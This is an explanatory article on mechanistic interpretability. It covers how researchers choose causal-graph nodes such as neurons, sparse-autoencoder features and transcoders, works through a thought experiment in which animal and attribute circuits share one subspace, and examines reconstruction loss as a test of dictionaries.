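# Choosing the variables of a causal graph so that a neural network's circuits come out sparse

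## Nodes, edges and circuits in a neural network

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of machine learning that tries to explain, step by step, how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. The explanation is usually a causal graph. Its nodes stand for quantities inside the network, and its edges stand for the direct influence of earlier quantities on later ones. A circuit is the part of the graph that carries out one behaviour, such as choosing between "is" and "are" to agree with a subject. Researchers have to decide which quantities become nodes before they can build the graph or look for circuits in it.

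A wrong choice of nodes spoils the analysis that follows. For instance, *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) points out that single neurons will explain little if the network stores its information in subspaces that do not line up with them. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey that sorts interpretability methods by the causal units they use, criticizes researchers for often leaving this choice unstated. The word "feature" further obscures the choice because it can mean a neuron, a direction, an element of a learned dictionary or a node in a circuit, according to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026). The most useful sense is the loosest one, in which a feature is a quantity that researchers take the network to represent and use.

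### What a transformer computes

A transformer, the design behind most large language models, splits its input text into tokens (words or fragments of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and revises those lists layer by layer. An activation vector is the list at one layer and one token position for a given input. We can picture it as a point in a space with one dimension per entry, from hundreds of dimensions in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

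*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes the layers as sharing a channel called the residual stream. Each layer adds its output to the stream, so the vector at any depth is the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. A layer "reads" from the stream by taking a dot product with a fixed vector of weights, and "writes" to it by adding a vector.

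Attention layers alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention layer consists of heads that work in parallel. Each head takes information from the stream at some token positions and adds it to the stream at another. A set of weights called the attention pattern determines which positions the information comes from. An MLP layer works on one position at a time. In its simplest form, each neuron measures the stream's vector along one direction, applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero), and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, to the stream. After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into logits, the scores for each possible next token.

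### Dictionaries, sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Many quantities seem to lie along directions of the activation vector. The classic example comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", as if gender had a direction of its own. If that holds generally, a network can store several features at once by adding their directions together, each scaled by its current value:

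a = Σ cᵢ fᵢ

Here a is the activation vector, the fᵢ are directions, and the cᵢ are their coefficients on this input. The set of directions is called a dictionary. It can contain more directions than the space has dimensions, in which case many sets of coefficients produce the same a, and choosing one requires a further rule. The usual rule is sparsity, which means that few coefficients should be nonzero.

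A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns such a dictionary from examples. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions on 8 billion activation vectors from the 512 neurons of a one-layer language model. The encoder computes each coefficient by applying a ReLU to a linear function of the activation vector, and the decoder sums the directions, each scaled by its coefficient. Training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt vector plus a penalty on the size of the coefficients.

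Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders, which are wide, sparsely active layers that predict an MLP layer's output from its input. A transcoder has nearly the same parts as an SAE, but it replaces a piece of the network's computation, whereas an SAE redescribes a vector that the network has already computed. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended this to a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the predicted outputs of that MLP layer and all later ones.

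### How the nodes fix the edges

Suppose a later unit reads along the vector r. It receives the number r·a, and substituting the dictionary's sum gives

r·a = Σ cᵢ (r·fᵢ)

Each term is the contribution of one node, so each direction fᵢ has an edge to the unit, with weight r·fᵢ, unless it is orthogonal to r. The researcher's choice of directions determines these edges and their weights.

A two-dimensional example shows how the choice of nodes changes the number of edges. Suppose a = (3, 1) and a unit reads along r = (1, 0). With the ordinary axes as nodes, the first axis contributes 3 and the second contributes 0, so the graph has one edge. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives the directions g₁ = (1, 1)/√2 and g₂ = (−1, 1)/√2. The coefficients of a become about 2.83 and −1.41, and the dot products of r with the new directions are about 0.71 and −0.71, so the contributions are 2 and 1. They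 still add up to 3, and the unit does exactly what it did before, but the graph now has two edges. In a thousand dimensions, a generic rotation turns the one edge into a thousand.

A second unit that reads along g₁ instead has one edge from the rotated axes and two from the ordinary ones. A network may well contain both kinds of unit. For example, some circuits might read a particular animal while others read an attribute such as size. In that case, neither basis keeps every circuit simple.

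The network itself does not always determine which variables should be the nodes. Elhage and colleagues observed that rotating the whole residual stream, together with every weight matrix that reads from it or writes to it, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) formally defines a circuit as a causal graph whose output equals the network's on a given set of inputs. It notes that changing the basis of a hidden variable and its function together gives another equally faithful graph, so matching the output is not enough to single out the nodes.

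With real dictionaries, the weighted sum only approximates a, which also leaves a remainder. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) gives this remainder its own nodes in the graph, called error nodes. In the paper's SAEs for Pythia-70M, a small language model, the remainder accounted for 1 to 15 per cent of the variance of the activation vectors. Error nodes keep the arithmetic exact, but nobody knows what they represent.

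The choice of replacement can change the length of a causal chain as well as its width. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found that single-layer transcoders produced a seven-step path of "Copenhagen" features, each feeding the next. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed them into features at layer 1. This shortens the graph, but they concede that it misdescribes the original network if that network really does reinforce the signal layer by layer.

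### One input or all inputs

Of the two factors in the edge formula, the coefficient cᵢ changes with the input, while the weight r·fᵢ is the same for all inputs. A per-input graph uses both factors to show the influences at work on one input. A global graph is meant to show the influences that hold over all inputs.

Nonlinear layers make the global graph hard to get. Between SAE features below an MLP layer and SAE features above it stand thousands of neurons, so the effect of one feature on another depends on what else is active. Dunefsky and colleagues give an example. An experiment on one input may show that a feature for Polish surnames switches on some later feature, but it cannot tell whether English surnames would do the same, or whether there are inputs on which the Polish feature is active and the later one stays off. With transcoders the nonlinearity sits inside the node. If feature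 i writes along dᵢ and a later feature j reads along eⱼ, the direct contribution of i to j at the same token position is

zᵢ (dᵢ·eⱼ)

where zᵢ is the activation of feature i on this input. The second factor comes from the weights alone. Using a similar product with the vectors of all the tokens in the vocabulary, they could tell what one feature of GPT-2 small responds to without running any text through the model: the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski".

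Ameisen and colleagues built per-input graphs on this principle and called them attribution graphs. They hold the attention patterns fixed at their values on the prompt, which makes every direct influence linear, so the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why the attention heads moved it. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so they prune the graph, typically cutting the number of nodes tenfold while losing about a fifth of the behaviour explained.

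Their attempt at global graphs ran into interference. Millions of features share one residual stream, so almost any two of them have a non-zero dot product, including pairs that are never active together. An edge between such a pair has a weight but no effect. When they listed the strongest connections of a feature that promotes the names of games, many had no evident link to games. Reweighting each connection by how often and how strongly the two features are active together removed much of the interference, but it also raised the rank of some connections whose raw weight was tiny, so the result depends a good deal on the statistics of the text. *Circuit Insights* (2025) compares global and prompt-specific graphs on the prompt "The team completed all". Some of the strongest weight-based connections reappear in the prompt's own graph, which also contains edges that depend on the preceding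 words. This is weak evidence that strong weights carry over from one context to another, because it comes from a single prompt.

### Ablation

An edge computed from a replacement model is still a prediction about the original network, which researchers test by intervening. They ablate a node by replacing its value with zero or its average over a dataset, and observe how later nodes and the output change. They can also set the node to the value it takes on a different input. For example, Marks and colleagues run the model on "The teacher", set one node to its value on "The teachers", and measure how far the model's preference shifts from "is" towards "are".

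Ablating a node replaces its value with a baseline, such as zero or an average. Zero is simple, but a node may never be near zero in normal use, so setting it to zero can put the network into a state it does not otherwise enter. An average stays closer to ordinary values. To test a whole circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure faithfulness, the share of the behaviour that remains.

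### Superposition, and the case against neurons

The most obvious nodes are the neurons. They come with the network, no one has to train a dictionary to find them, and their axes are not arbitrary, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call a basis like this privileged. But for several years most researchers regarded neurons as poor nodes, because so many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues cite a neuron in an image classifier that responds to cat faces and to the fronts of cars, and one in their own small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

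The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. Elhage and colleagues showed in 2022 that this can happen. They trained a small network to compress five features into two numbers and recover them through a ReLU. The network kept only the two most important features when all five were usually present, but networks of this kind stored extra features in overlapping directions when each feature was rarely present.

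Sparse features are seldom active at the same time, so a network can represent more of them than it has dimensions with little interference. For example, suppose five features are represented by directions spaced evenly around a plane, so that neighbours are 72 degrees apart. If one feature is active with strength 1, it produces a reading of cos 72° ≈ 0.31 along each of its two neighbours and cos 144° ≈ −0.81 along the other two. The ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, and a small negative bias removes the 0.31 readings but also weakens the true signal. When several features are active at once, the unwanted readings add up and the ReLU and bias no longer remove them.

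If features outnumber neurons, some neurons must take part in several features. But neurons can also become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues imagine a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69, so training on next-token prediction favours the polysemantic neuron.

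Early comparisons also found smaller circuits with SAE features than with neurons. In Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues could explain most of the model's performance on subject-verb agreement with fewer than 100 nodes, counting both SAE features and error nodes, but needed about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it. The comparison favored the features in two ways. Each error node bundles many dimensions into one, as Marks and colleagues noted, and their "neurons" included coordinates of vectors to which the model applies no elementwise nonlinear function.

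Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, repeated the test on a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, using the values inside the MLP layers, directly after the nonlinearity. The resulting circuits were about a hundred times smaller than those built from the axes of the MLP outputs. With a better method for scoring each neuron's influence, a circuit of about 200 neurons was almost perfectly faithful on the same kind of task.

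Transcoders recover many individual neurons as features. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 open-source transcoders for features whose reading and writing directions both match those of one neuron. Such features supply over half of all feature activity in late layers, but often close to none in early layers. Neurons also do badly on narrow concepts. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the text that most strongly activated the best-matching transcoder feature contained the phrase 75.6 per cent of the time, compared with almost never for the best-matching neuron. The main results cover single-layer transcoders in models of 1 to 27 billion parameters, none of them of the mixture-of-experts type that now dominates among large open models. Within these limits, neurons seem to be reasonable nodes in the later layers but weak ones for rare, specific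 features.

### Features of the activations and features of the model

In January 2025, researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, formulated the choice of nodes more precisely by distinguishing features of the activations from features of the model. Features of the activations are the decomposition that would let someone record a layer's activation vectors in the fewest bits. Features of the model are the quantities the network itself uses in its computation. One way to define them is as the decomposition that gives the causal graph of the whole model the fewest edges, with separate modules for circuits that do different things. The second condition is needed because treating each layer as a single node would leave very few edges but explain nothing.

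Activation vectors inherit structure from the data whether or not the network uses it. For example, a model might treat two inputs, x and y, as independent even though their values in the dataset always fall on one complicated curve. Anyone who studies the activation vectors will find the curve, and a compact description of them will exploit it, but no later computation depends on it.

In another of their examples, the surplus structure comes from the network itself. An MLP layer of ten neurons receives a number x and must approximate x² as a weighted sum of ten functions of the form ReLU(ax + b). The output depends on only one direction in the layer's ten-dimensional activation space. If that direction is a node, the output has one edge, instead of the ten it has when the neurons are nodes. The activations also vary with x along the nine directions at right angles to the useful one, and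 nothing in the training of a dictionary on the activation vectors alone favors the useful direction.

In a toy layer, the output weights plainly show which direction is useful. To give a case where they don't, the Apollo researchers describe a layer of 40,000 neurons that computes 80,000 such functions, each spread over ten neurons. The subspaces overlap, so inspection doesn't reveal which directions the next layer uses. A dictionary might still return directions that look meaningful because they cluster around real circuits, but those directions would connect to the next layer in a very complicated way. These cases are constructed, so they don't show how often the two kinds of feature differ in a trained language model.

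Researchers judge a choice of variables by four main criteria. Reconstruction loss measures how closely a weighted sum of dictionary vectors matches the activation vector, normally at a given level of sparsity. Agreement with linear probes measures whether the chosen variables match quantities that a linear function fitted to labelled examples can read from the same vector. Causal abstraction requires that interventions on a simple high-level model have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the network. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) describes distributed alignment search as a test of whether subspaces of the activations represent the variables of such a model. Circuit sparsity measures how few nodes and edges are needed to account for a behaviour at a given level of faithfulness.

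## An example where no dictionary keeps every circuit simple

Lucius Bushnaq, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, devised a thought experiment in which the terms of the weighted sum cannot be the network's features, whichever dictionary is used. In his imaginary language model, some circuits read animals, others read attributes of animals, and both kinds read from the same small part of the activation vector. Each circuit that reads an attribute has a thousand edges if a researcher makes the animals into nodes, and each circuit that reads an animal has fifty edges if the attributes are the nodes instead.

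### Three assumptions about features

Bushnaq separates three assumptions that researchers often run together:

1. Features are scalar. The value of feature i on input x is a single number, cᵢ(x).
2. Features are linearly readable. A dot product with some direction fᵢ approximately recovers that number, so cᵢ(x) ≈ fᵢ·a(x).
3. Features sum to the activation. The activation vector is a(x) = Σ cᵢ(x) fᵢ, where the sum runs over every feature the model represents at that layer.

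The sum is a separate claim from readability because it constrains all the features together, while readability concerns one feature at a time. Bushnaq thinks many people treat the sum as a consequence of readability.

The sum assumption is still common. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026), a paper on how networks lose old abilities as they learn new ones, adopts it as a working hypothesis. Part of the confusion comes from the phrase "linear representation hypothesis", which people use for readability, for the sum, or for both. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) name the two claims separately and prove that they require different numbers of dimensions. Suppose a layer stores m features as a sum, and at most k of them are active at once. If later layers may decode the features by any method, the layer needs on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions.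 If a dot product has to recover each feature, the requirement grows roughly with k². A layer can therefore be wide enough to hold its features as a sum but too narrow for dot products to read them. In Bushnaq's example, by contrast, every feature is readable but the features do not sum to the activation vector.

### Four animals and two attributes

A version with two dimensions is small enough to work through by hand. The attributes are size, with direction (1, 0), and furriness, with direction (0, 1). Four animals have these vectors:

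| Animal | Size | Furriness |
|---|---|---|
| Elephant | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| Bear | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Shrew | −0.8 | 0.6 |
| Lizard | −0.6 | −0.8 |

Each vector has length 1. One animal is present at a time, so the activation vector is simply that animal's vector.

One circuit computes size by taking the dot product with (1, 0), which gives, for example, 0.8 for an elephant and −0.8 for a shrew. Another circuit detects elephants. It takes the dot product with (0.8, −0.6), which gives 1 for the elephant, 0 for the bear and the lizard, and −1 for the shrew. A ReLU turns the −1 into 0, so the output is 1 for elephants and 0 for everything else. The same method works for the other three animals. All six features are single numbers, and a dot product (followed by a ReLU for the animals) recovers each one.

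The nodes can instead be the four animals. On any input, the animal present has coefficient 1 and the others have 0, and the weighted sum equals the activation vector exactly. The size circuit has four edges, with weights 0.8, 0.6, −0.8 and −0.6. The elephant circuit has only one edge that affects its output, with weight 1 from the elephant node. It also has an edge of weight −1 from the shrew node, but when a shrew appears, the ReLU turns the negative input into 0.

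With the two attributes as nodes, the sum is again exact. The size circuit has one edge, and the elephant circuit has two, with weights 0.8 and −0.6. When an elephant is present, size contributes 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and furriness contributes (−0.6) × (−0.6) = 0.36, which add up to the required 1.

Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation vector exactly, so reconstruction error gives no reason to prefer either. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) makes the general point that a reconstruction can succeed without identifying the underlying directions. This example has the further problem that neither set of directions is the single correct one, because the network uses both.

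### Why a dictionary of all six directions fails

The obvious remedy is a dictionary that contains the animals and the attributes together. Give every node the value that the corresponding circuit reads. With an elephant present, the elephant node has coefficient 1, size has 0.8 and furriness has −0.6. The sum is

1·(0.8, −0.6) + 0.8·(1, 0) − 0.6·(0, 1) = (1.6, −1.2)

which is twice the activation vector. This is bound to happen. The animal terms already add up to the whole vector, and so do the attribute terms, so the two together make 2a.

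Halving every coefficient repairs the sum and spoils the circuits. The elephant node now has 0.5, size has 0.4 and furriness has −0.3. The elephant circuit still receives 1, but the contributions are

0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.8 + (−0.3) × (−0.6) = 0.5 + 0.32 + 0.18

Half of the signal comes from the elephant node and half comes through the attributes. The size circuit receives 0.4 from the elephant node and 0.4 from the size node, for a total of 0.8. Over all inputs, the elephant circuit has three edges that matter and the size circuit has five. Each has more edges than it had under either smaller dictionary.

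Dividing the weight 70 to 30 instead of equally only changes the shares. Keeping the coefficients at their true values and halving the lengths of the six direction vectors gives exactly the same contributions as before. A better encoder does not help either. Bushnaq points out that the difficulty would remain even if researchers could use any function to compute the coefficients and knew the best one. The sum is 2a as long as the directions keep their full length and the coefficients equal the numbers that the circuits read.

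### A thousand animals and fifty attributes

The problem looks mild in two dimensions because a graph with eight edges is easy to follow. Bushnaq's own version has 1,000 animals in a 50-dimensional subspace of the activation space. Fifty attribute directions, such as furriness, size and tail length, span the subspace, and each animal is a particular setting of these attributes. Some circuits look up facts about elephants or parrots. Others use attributes, for example to infer that a furry animal in the room may trouble people with allergies. The size direction also represents the size of houses and economies, so circuits unrelated to animals read it too.

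A dot product can pick out an animal fairly well in 50 dimensions. Two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√50, or 0.14, so a circuit that reads the elephant direction receives 1 from an elephant and about 0.14, positive or negative, from a parrot. Among a thousand random directions, a few will lie closer to the elephant's. The nearest would overlap with it by roughly 0.4, and a circuit would need a negative bias to ignore that animal. Readability therefore holds approximately, which is all the assumption requires.

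The table counts the edges of one animal circuit and one attribute circuit, leaving out the weak interference between different animals.

| Nodes | Elephant circuit, all inputs | Size circuit, all inputs | Elephant circuit, one elephant input | Size circuit, one elephant input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 animals | 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 attributes | 50 | 1 | 50 | 1 |
| All 1,050 at half strength | 51 | 1,001 | 51 | 2 |

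Suppose the model has one circuit for each animal and one for each attribute. If every circuit could have its own variable as a node, 1,050 edges would be enough. The animal dictionary needs 51,000 edges and the attribute dictionary needs 50,050. The combined dictionary needs 101,050, the sum of the other two.

The last two columns of the table show why per-input graphs, such as the attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, hide part of the problem. Animals are sparse, so on an input about an elephant only the elephant node is active, and the size circuit appears to have one edge. On an input about a parrot, the only edge comes from the parrot node. A researcher who saw only the elephant graph could reasonably conclude that the circuit responds to elephants. To discover that it responds to size, the researcher would have to compare the graphs for many animals and notice that the edge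 weights vary with the animals' size.

Per-input graphs don't simplify the attribute dictionary's circuits in the same way. An elephant has some value for nearly all fifty attributes, so the elephant circuit keeps its fifty edges on every input. Per-input graphs therefore make the animal dictionary look better than it is. Training a sparse autoencoder on this subspace would also favor the animal dictionary, because it rebuilds the vector with one non-zero coefficient, while the attribute dictionary needs about fifty.

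### Whether the animals are features at all

Several readers of the example objected that the attributes are the real units and an elephant is only a bundle of them. On this view, a good dictionary should contain "red" and "triangle", which can vary freely, but not "red triangle".

*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* reports a weakness of this kind: sparse autoencoders learn common combinations of features as single directions, even in a toy network with two hidden dimensions. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, the Apollo Research post that distinguished features of the activations from features of the model, gives a similar case. A model represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and its later layers use colour and shape separately. A sparse autoencoder with four directions will learn one direction for each kind of object,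 because that takes one active coefficient per input instead of two.

The combined dictionary is not always the sparser one. If three colours and three shapes were active at once, it would need nine coefficients and the separate dictionary would need six. Which dictionary is sparser depends on the statistics of the data, not on the circuits that read the coefficients.

In the coloured-shapes case, the right variables are colour and shape, and the autoencoder misses them. The animal case has no single right set of variables, because circuits read "elephant" as well as "size". Bushnaq doesn't mind calling the attributes the base units, but some directions in the space they span would still be special because whole circuits depend on them. A graph built from attributes would make those circuits very hard to recognise.

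Adam Newgas took the objection further. He argues that when the model recalls that elephants are afraid of mice, its circuit checks for grey, big, mammal and so on. This list would be tedious, and the model would repeat it in every circuit that involved elephants, but Newgas considers it a faithful account of what the model does. Bushnaq replies that describing every feature of every network as a combination of neurons is equally faithful, and that people gave up on such descriptions because they could not understand them. The repetition also supports Bushnaq's view. If the same fifty weights appear in a hundred circuits, the shortest way to describe those circuits is to define the combination once and then refer to it by name.

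A similar argument took place in the comments on *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*. One reader argued that little is lost if a method finds the right concepts but divides them differently from the model, because anyone who wants the influence of "red" can add the influence of "red square" to that of "red circle". Someone replied that the same argument would justify using the raw neuron values. Those represent the activations with no error, and every feature is some combination of them, but the whole purpose of a decomposition is to work out which combinations matter. The reader answered that "red square" is at least a concept people understand, whereas a neuron's value often is not.

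How much this distinction matters depends on the purpose. Someone who only wants to know which concepts a model represents could use either animals or attributes. Someone reading a causal graph also has to make sense of its edges. It is easy to add up two edges to recover "red", but to recover "size" from a thousand edges, the reader must already know that they add up to size.

### Tiny elephants

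In the two-dimensional version, the model cannot represent a tiny elephant, because being an elephant includes being large. If "tiny" is the direction opposite to size, (−1, 0), adding it to the elephant gives (−0.2, −0.6). The elephant circuit's reading drops from 1 to 0.2, while a circuit for lizards would read 0.6, so the result is closer to a lizard than to an elephant.

In fifty dimensions, adding an attribute interferes much less with the animal reading. An elephant's vector has length 1 spread over fifty attributes, so its component along any one of them is typically about 1/√50, or 0.14. Adding "tiny" lowers the elephant reading only to about 0.86, or somewhat lower if size stands out among an elephant's attributes. The model can also learn a circuit that reads the sum of the elephant and tiny directions and stores facts specific to tiny elephants. Alternatively, it could give the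 tiny elephant its own point among the animals, as if it were a separate species that looked like a small elephant. Bushnaq calls that species the "exampledon" and treats it as a different representation from elephant plus tiny.

Bushnaq concedes part of the objection. The model cannot specify a rabbit and also give its attributes arbitrary values. It can add a few attributes to the rabbit's vector, and circuits for rabbits will still respond. But a circuit that reads one of those attributes receives the added amount plus the amount rabbits already have, so a cute rabbit comes out a little cuter than "cute" alone. Bushnaq finds this unsurprising and compares it to how associations work in a human mind.

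Giving each animal a direction unrelated to its attributes would still limit how many features can be active together. Even if all the directions in a 50-dimensional space are random, only about √50, or seven, features can be active at once before interference makes the readings unreliable. This square-root limit matches the k² result of Garg and colleagues up to logarithmic factors.

### Fine-tuning and the missing elephant

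Newgas also proposed a way to show that the model has no real concept of an elephant. Suppose further training teaches the model how many points each animal's name scores in Scrabble, by squeezing one more attribute into the space. The old circuit about mice still checks for grey, big and mammal, but new circuits check for grey, big, mammal and high-scoring. If an interpretability tool had named the old combination "elephant", there would now be two combinations and no common element to attach the name to. In an ordinary model, Newgas argues, something would remain of "elephant" after subtracting every fact about elephants, and old and new circuits would both use it.

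Bushnaq agreed that this was a real hazard for circuit analysis, and argued that a good tool should show two circuits reading two closely related directions rather than merge the two. But Bushnaq thought the same hazard could arise in an ordinary model. Its elephant direction could shift slightly during fine-tuning, perhaps because newly learned features lie too close to the old direction. Circuits formed later would then read the new direction, while older ones read the old. The older circuits might adapt in time, but so might the circuits in the animal example. Bushnaq granted that the difference between the two directions would be meaningful in one case and arbitrary in the other, but saw no reason why that should affect a tool precise enough to detect the difference.

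Bushnaq also offered a variant for readers who still wanted the elephant's representation to include something beyond its attributes. The thousand animals occupy a 100-dimensional subspace. Their positions correspond to attributes in fifty of the dimensions and are random in the other fifty, which gives each animal a label that does not depend on its attributes. Bushnaq argued that any dictionary would still leave some circuits messy, and that the essential ingredient is that the features have a meaningful arrangement which some circuits use.

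This is correct only if circuits that identify a particular animal use its label alone, a condition Bushnaq leaves implicit. In the variant, a dictionary of the fifty attributes plus a thousand labels does sum to the activation vector, with coefficients equal to the true values. A circuit that identified elephants by the label alone would have one edge, and the attribute circuits would be simple as well. But a circuit that reads the elephant's whole vector would also have edges from the attribute nodes. If the label and the attributes each make up half of the vector's squared length, this circuit gets half its signal from the label node and the other half from fifty attribute nodes.

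Training would somewhat favor a circuit that reads the whole vector, because it would pick up less interference from other animals. A random animal interferes by about 1/√100, or 0.10, along the full 100-dimensional direction. The interference would be about 0.14 for a circuit that used only the label, scaled up to give the same reading for elephants.

### Choosing the nodes afresh for each input

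Another commenter suggested dropping the fixed choice of features and using whichever ones describe each input most briefly. An ordinary bunny would be "bunny", and a particularly cute one would be "bunny plus 0.2 cute", which is far shorter than a sum over many animals or over fifty attributes. This is an attractive way to describe activation vectors, and it uses both animal and attribute features.

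It fails as a description of the circuits, because circuits for animals and circuits for attributes run on the same input. If an ordinary bunny has a cuteness of 0.5, then on the cute bunny the circuit that reads cuteness receives 0.7, with 0.2 from the "cute" node and 0.5 from the "bunny" node. On the ordinary bunny, the "cute" node is at zero, and the circuit still receives 0.5 from the "bunny" node. The "cute" node therefore does not hold the quantity that the cuteness circuit uses, and over all inputs that circuit also has edges from every animal node.

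The commenter is still right that an account of a network may be simpler if its features don't have to form a dictionary. One of the comments on *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* suggests thinking of the activation vector as something that later units project onto various directions, without assuming that it is a sum of vectors in those directions. In the example, this would give 1,050 nodes, each defined as a dot product with the activation vector, and one edge per circuit.

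The nodes of that graph constrain each other, because a 50-dimensional vector cannot take on 1,050 independent readings, so ablating one node disturbs many others. In the small version, subtracting the elephant's vector from the activation also sets the size reading to zero. An experimenter also still needs a way to find the 1,050 directions. Bushnaq proposes starting with the computation and inferring the features from what each simple piece of it reads and writes. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) pursues this plan by splitting up the weights.

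### A possibility, without a measurement

The animal model is imaginary. It proves that scalar, linearly readable features need not form a dictionary, but it doesn't show how often they fail to form one in trained networks. Bushnaq guesses that the readability assumption mostly holds in language models, while the scalar and sum assumptions do not. Bushnaq doubts the sum assumption because a language model seems to consist of a great many circuits, which need not all share one set of directions.

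This makes the animal case plausible but does not show that it occurs. Researchers have found features arranged in circles and curves in real language models, but we cannot tell from the shape alone which directions the circuits read. Direct evidence would have to come from the circuits themselves. An example would be one circuit that reads "elephant" and another that reads "size" from the same subspace at the same layer, where any dictionary that simplifies one circuit complicates the other.

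## Reconstruction loss as a test of the chosen variables

Reconstruction loss is the most common test of a dictionary and the easiest to run, since it needs no labelled examples and no hypothesis about what the network computes. A large loss shows that the dictionary leaves something out. But very different dictionaries can reconstruct the same activation vectors, so a small loss is only weak evidence that a dictionary's directions are the right nodes.

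### Squared error and sparsity

The standard objective for training an SAE on activation vectors a is

L = ‖a − Σ cᵢ fᵢ‖² + λ Σ |cᵢ|

The constant λ sets the trade-off between reconstruction error and the size of the coefficients. The penalty has the side effect of shrinking every coefficient towards zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) avoided this in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* by keeping only the k largest coefficients on each input and setting the rest to zero, so squared error is the only term left to minimise.

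Researchers usually report L0, the average number of non-zero coefficients per input, and the squared error. They often divide the squared error by the squared error of always guessing the average vector, which gives the fraction of variance unexplained.

Neither reconstruction error nor L0, the number of active variables, means much alone. The neurons of a layer rebuild its activation vector perfectly without any training, but many of them are active at once. At the other extreme, Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could contain a direction for every possible activation vector. It would rebuild each vector perfectly with a single coefficient but reveal no structure. Real dictionaries fall between these extremes, so researchers compare them by plotting error against L0.

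### Measuring the damage to the output

Squared error counts all directions equally, although some may not affect the network's output. A more relevant test is to put the rebuilt vector back into the network, run the remaining layers and examine the predictions. The increase in cross-entropy loss measures the damage. This loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the actual next token. The KL divergence compares the original and altered probabilities of all possible next tokens, so it also registers changes that don't affect the correct token's probability.

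Many papers turn the cross-entropy increase into a percentage called loss recovered:

(loss after ablation − loss with the SAE) / (loss after ablation − original loss)

Suppose the original model has a loss of 2, the model with the SAE inserted has a loss of 3, and setting the whole activation vector to zero gives a loss of 13. The SAE then recovers 10/11 of the loss, or about 91 per cent. The score is this high only because zeroing the residual stream halfway through a model practically destroys it. A less damaging baseline gives a lower score. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) reports that the smallest GPT-2 dictionary in the study recovered 91.5 per cent of the loss against zero and 87.6 per cent against the average activation.

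Gao and colleagues proposed measuring instead how much pretraining compute a model would need to reach the same loss as the model with the SAE inserted. Suppose that loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. A rise in loss from 2 to 3 is then equivalent to dividing the compute by 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300. An SAE equivalent to dividing the compute by ten would raise the loss from 2 to 2.24, and would still score 98 per cent on loss recovered.

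In 2024, Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million directions on GPT-4's residual stream. It scored 98.2 per cent against zero ablation, but with its reconstruction inserted, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with 10 per cent of the compute. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) still used this figure to illustrate how much performance is lost by inserting an SAE. Bushnaq guessed that most SAEs would do worse, matching models trained with between 1 and 10 per cent of the original compute. These numbers are for one SAE at one layer, and a circuit usually needs several layers replaced at once.

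Measuring compute recovered requires a scaling curve for the model, which outsiders rarely have. Bushnaq and colleagues note in their work on splitting up the weights that comparing it across models also assumes their developers used compute about equally well. A large model might lose most of its circuits and still predict common tokens fairly well, so even this measure may understate how much structure is missing.

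### The best direction for rebuilding is not always the one in use

Squared error doesn't measure how reconstruction errors affect the output, as a three-neuron version of the layer that approximates x² shows. Let x range evenly from 0 to 3, and let the neurons compute ReLU(x), ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(x − 2). The next layer reads them with weights 1, 2 and 2, so its output equals x² at 0, 1, 2 and 3 and is linear in between. Only the component of the activation vector along (1, 2, 2) affects this output.

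Suppose we keep only one direction of variation around the average vector. The direction that minimises squared error is about (0.77, 0.59, 0.22), and it preserves 96 per cent of the variance, while (1, 2, 2) preserves only 63 per cent. But keeping the first changes the outputs 0, 1, 4 and 9 to roughly −0.7, 1.2, 4.5 and 8.3, while keeping (1, 2, 2) leaves them unchanged. Squared error therefore ranks the two directions in the wrong order. An SAE could also use many directions, each to reconstruct a short stretch of the curve that the activations trace, without finding the direction that the next layer reads.

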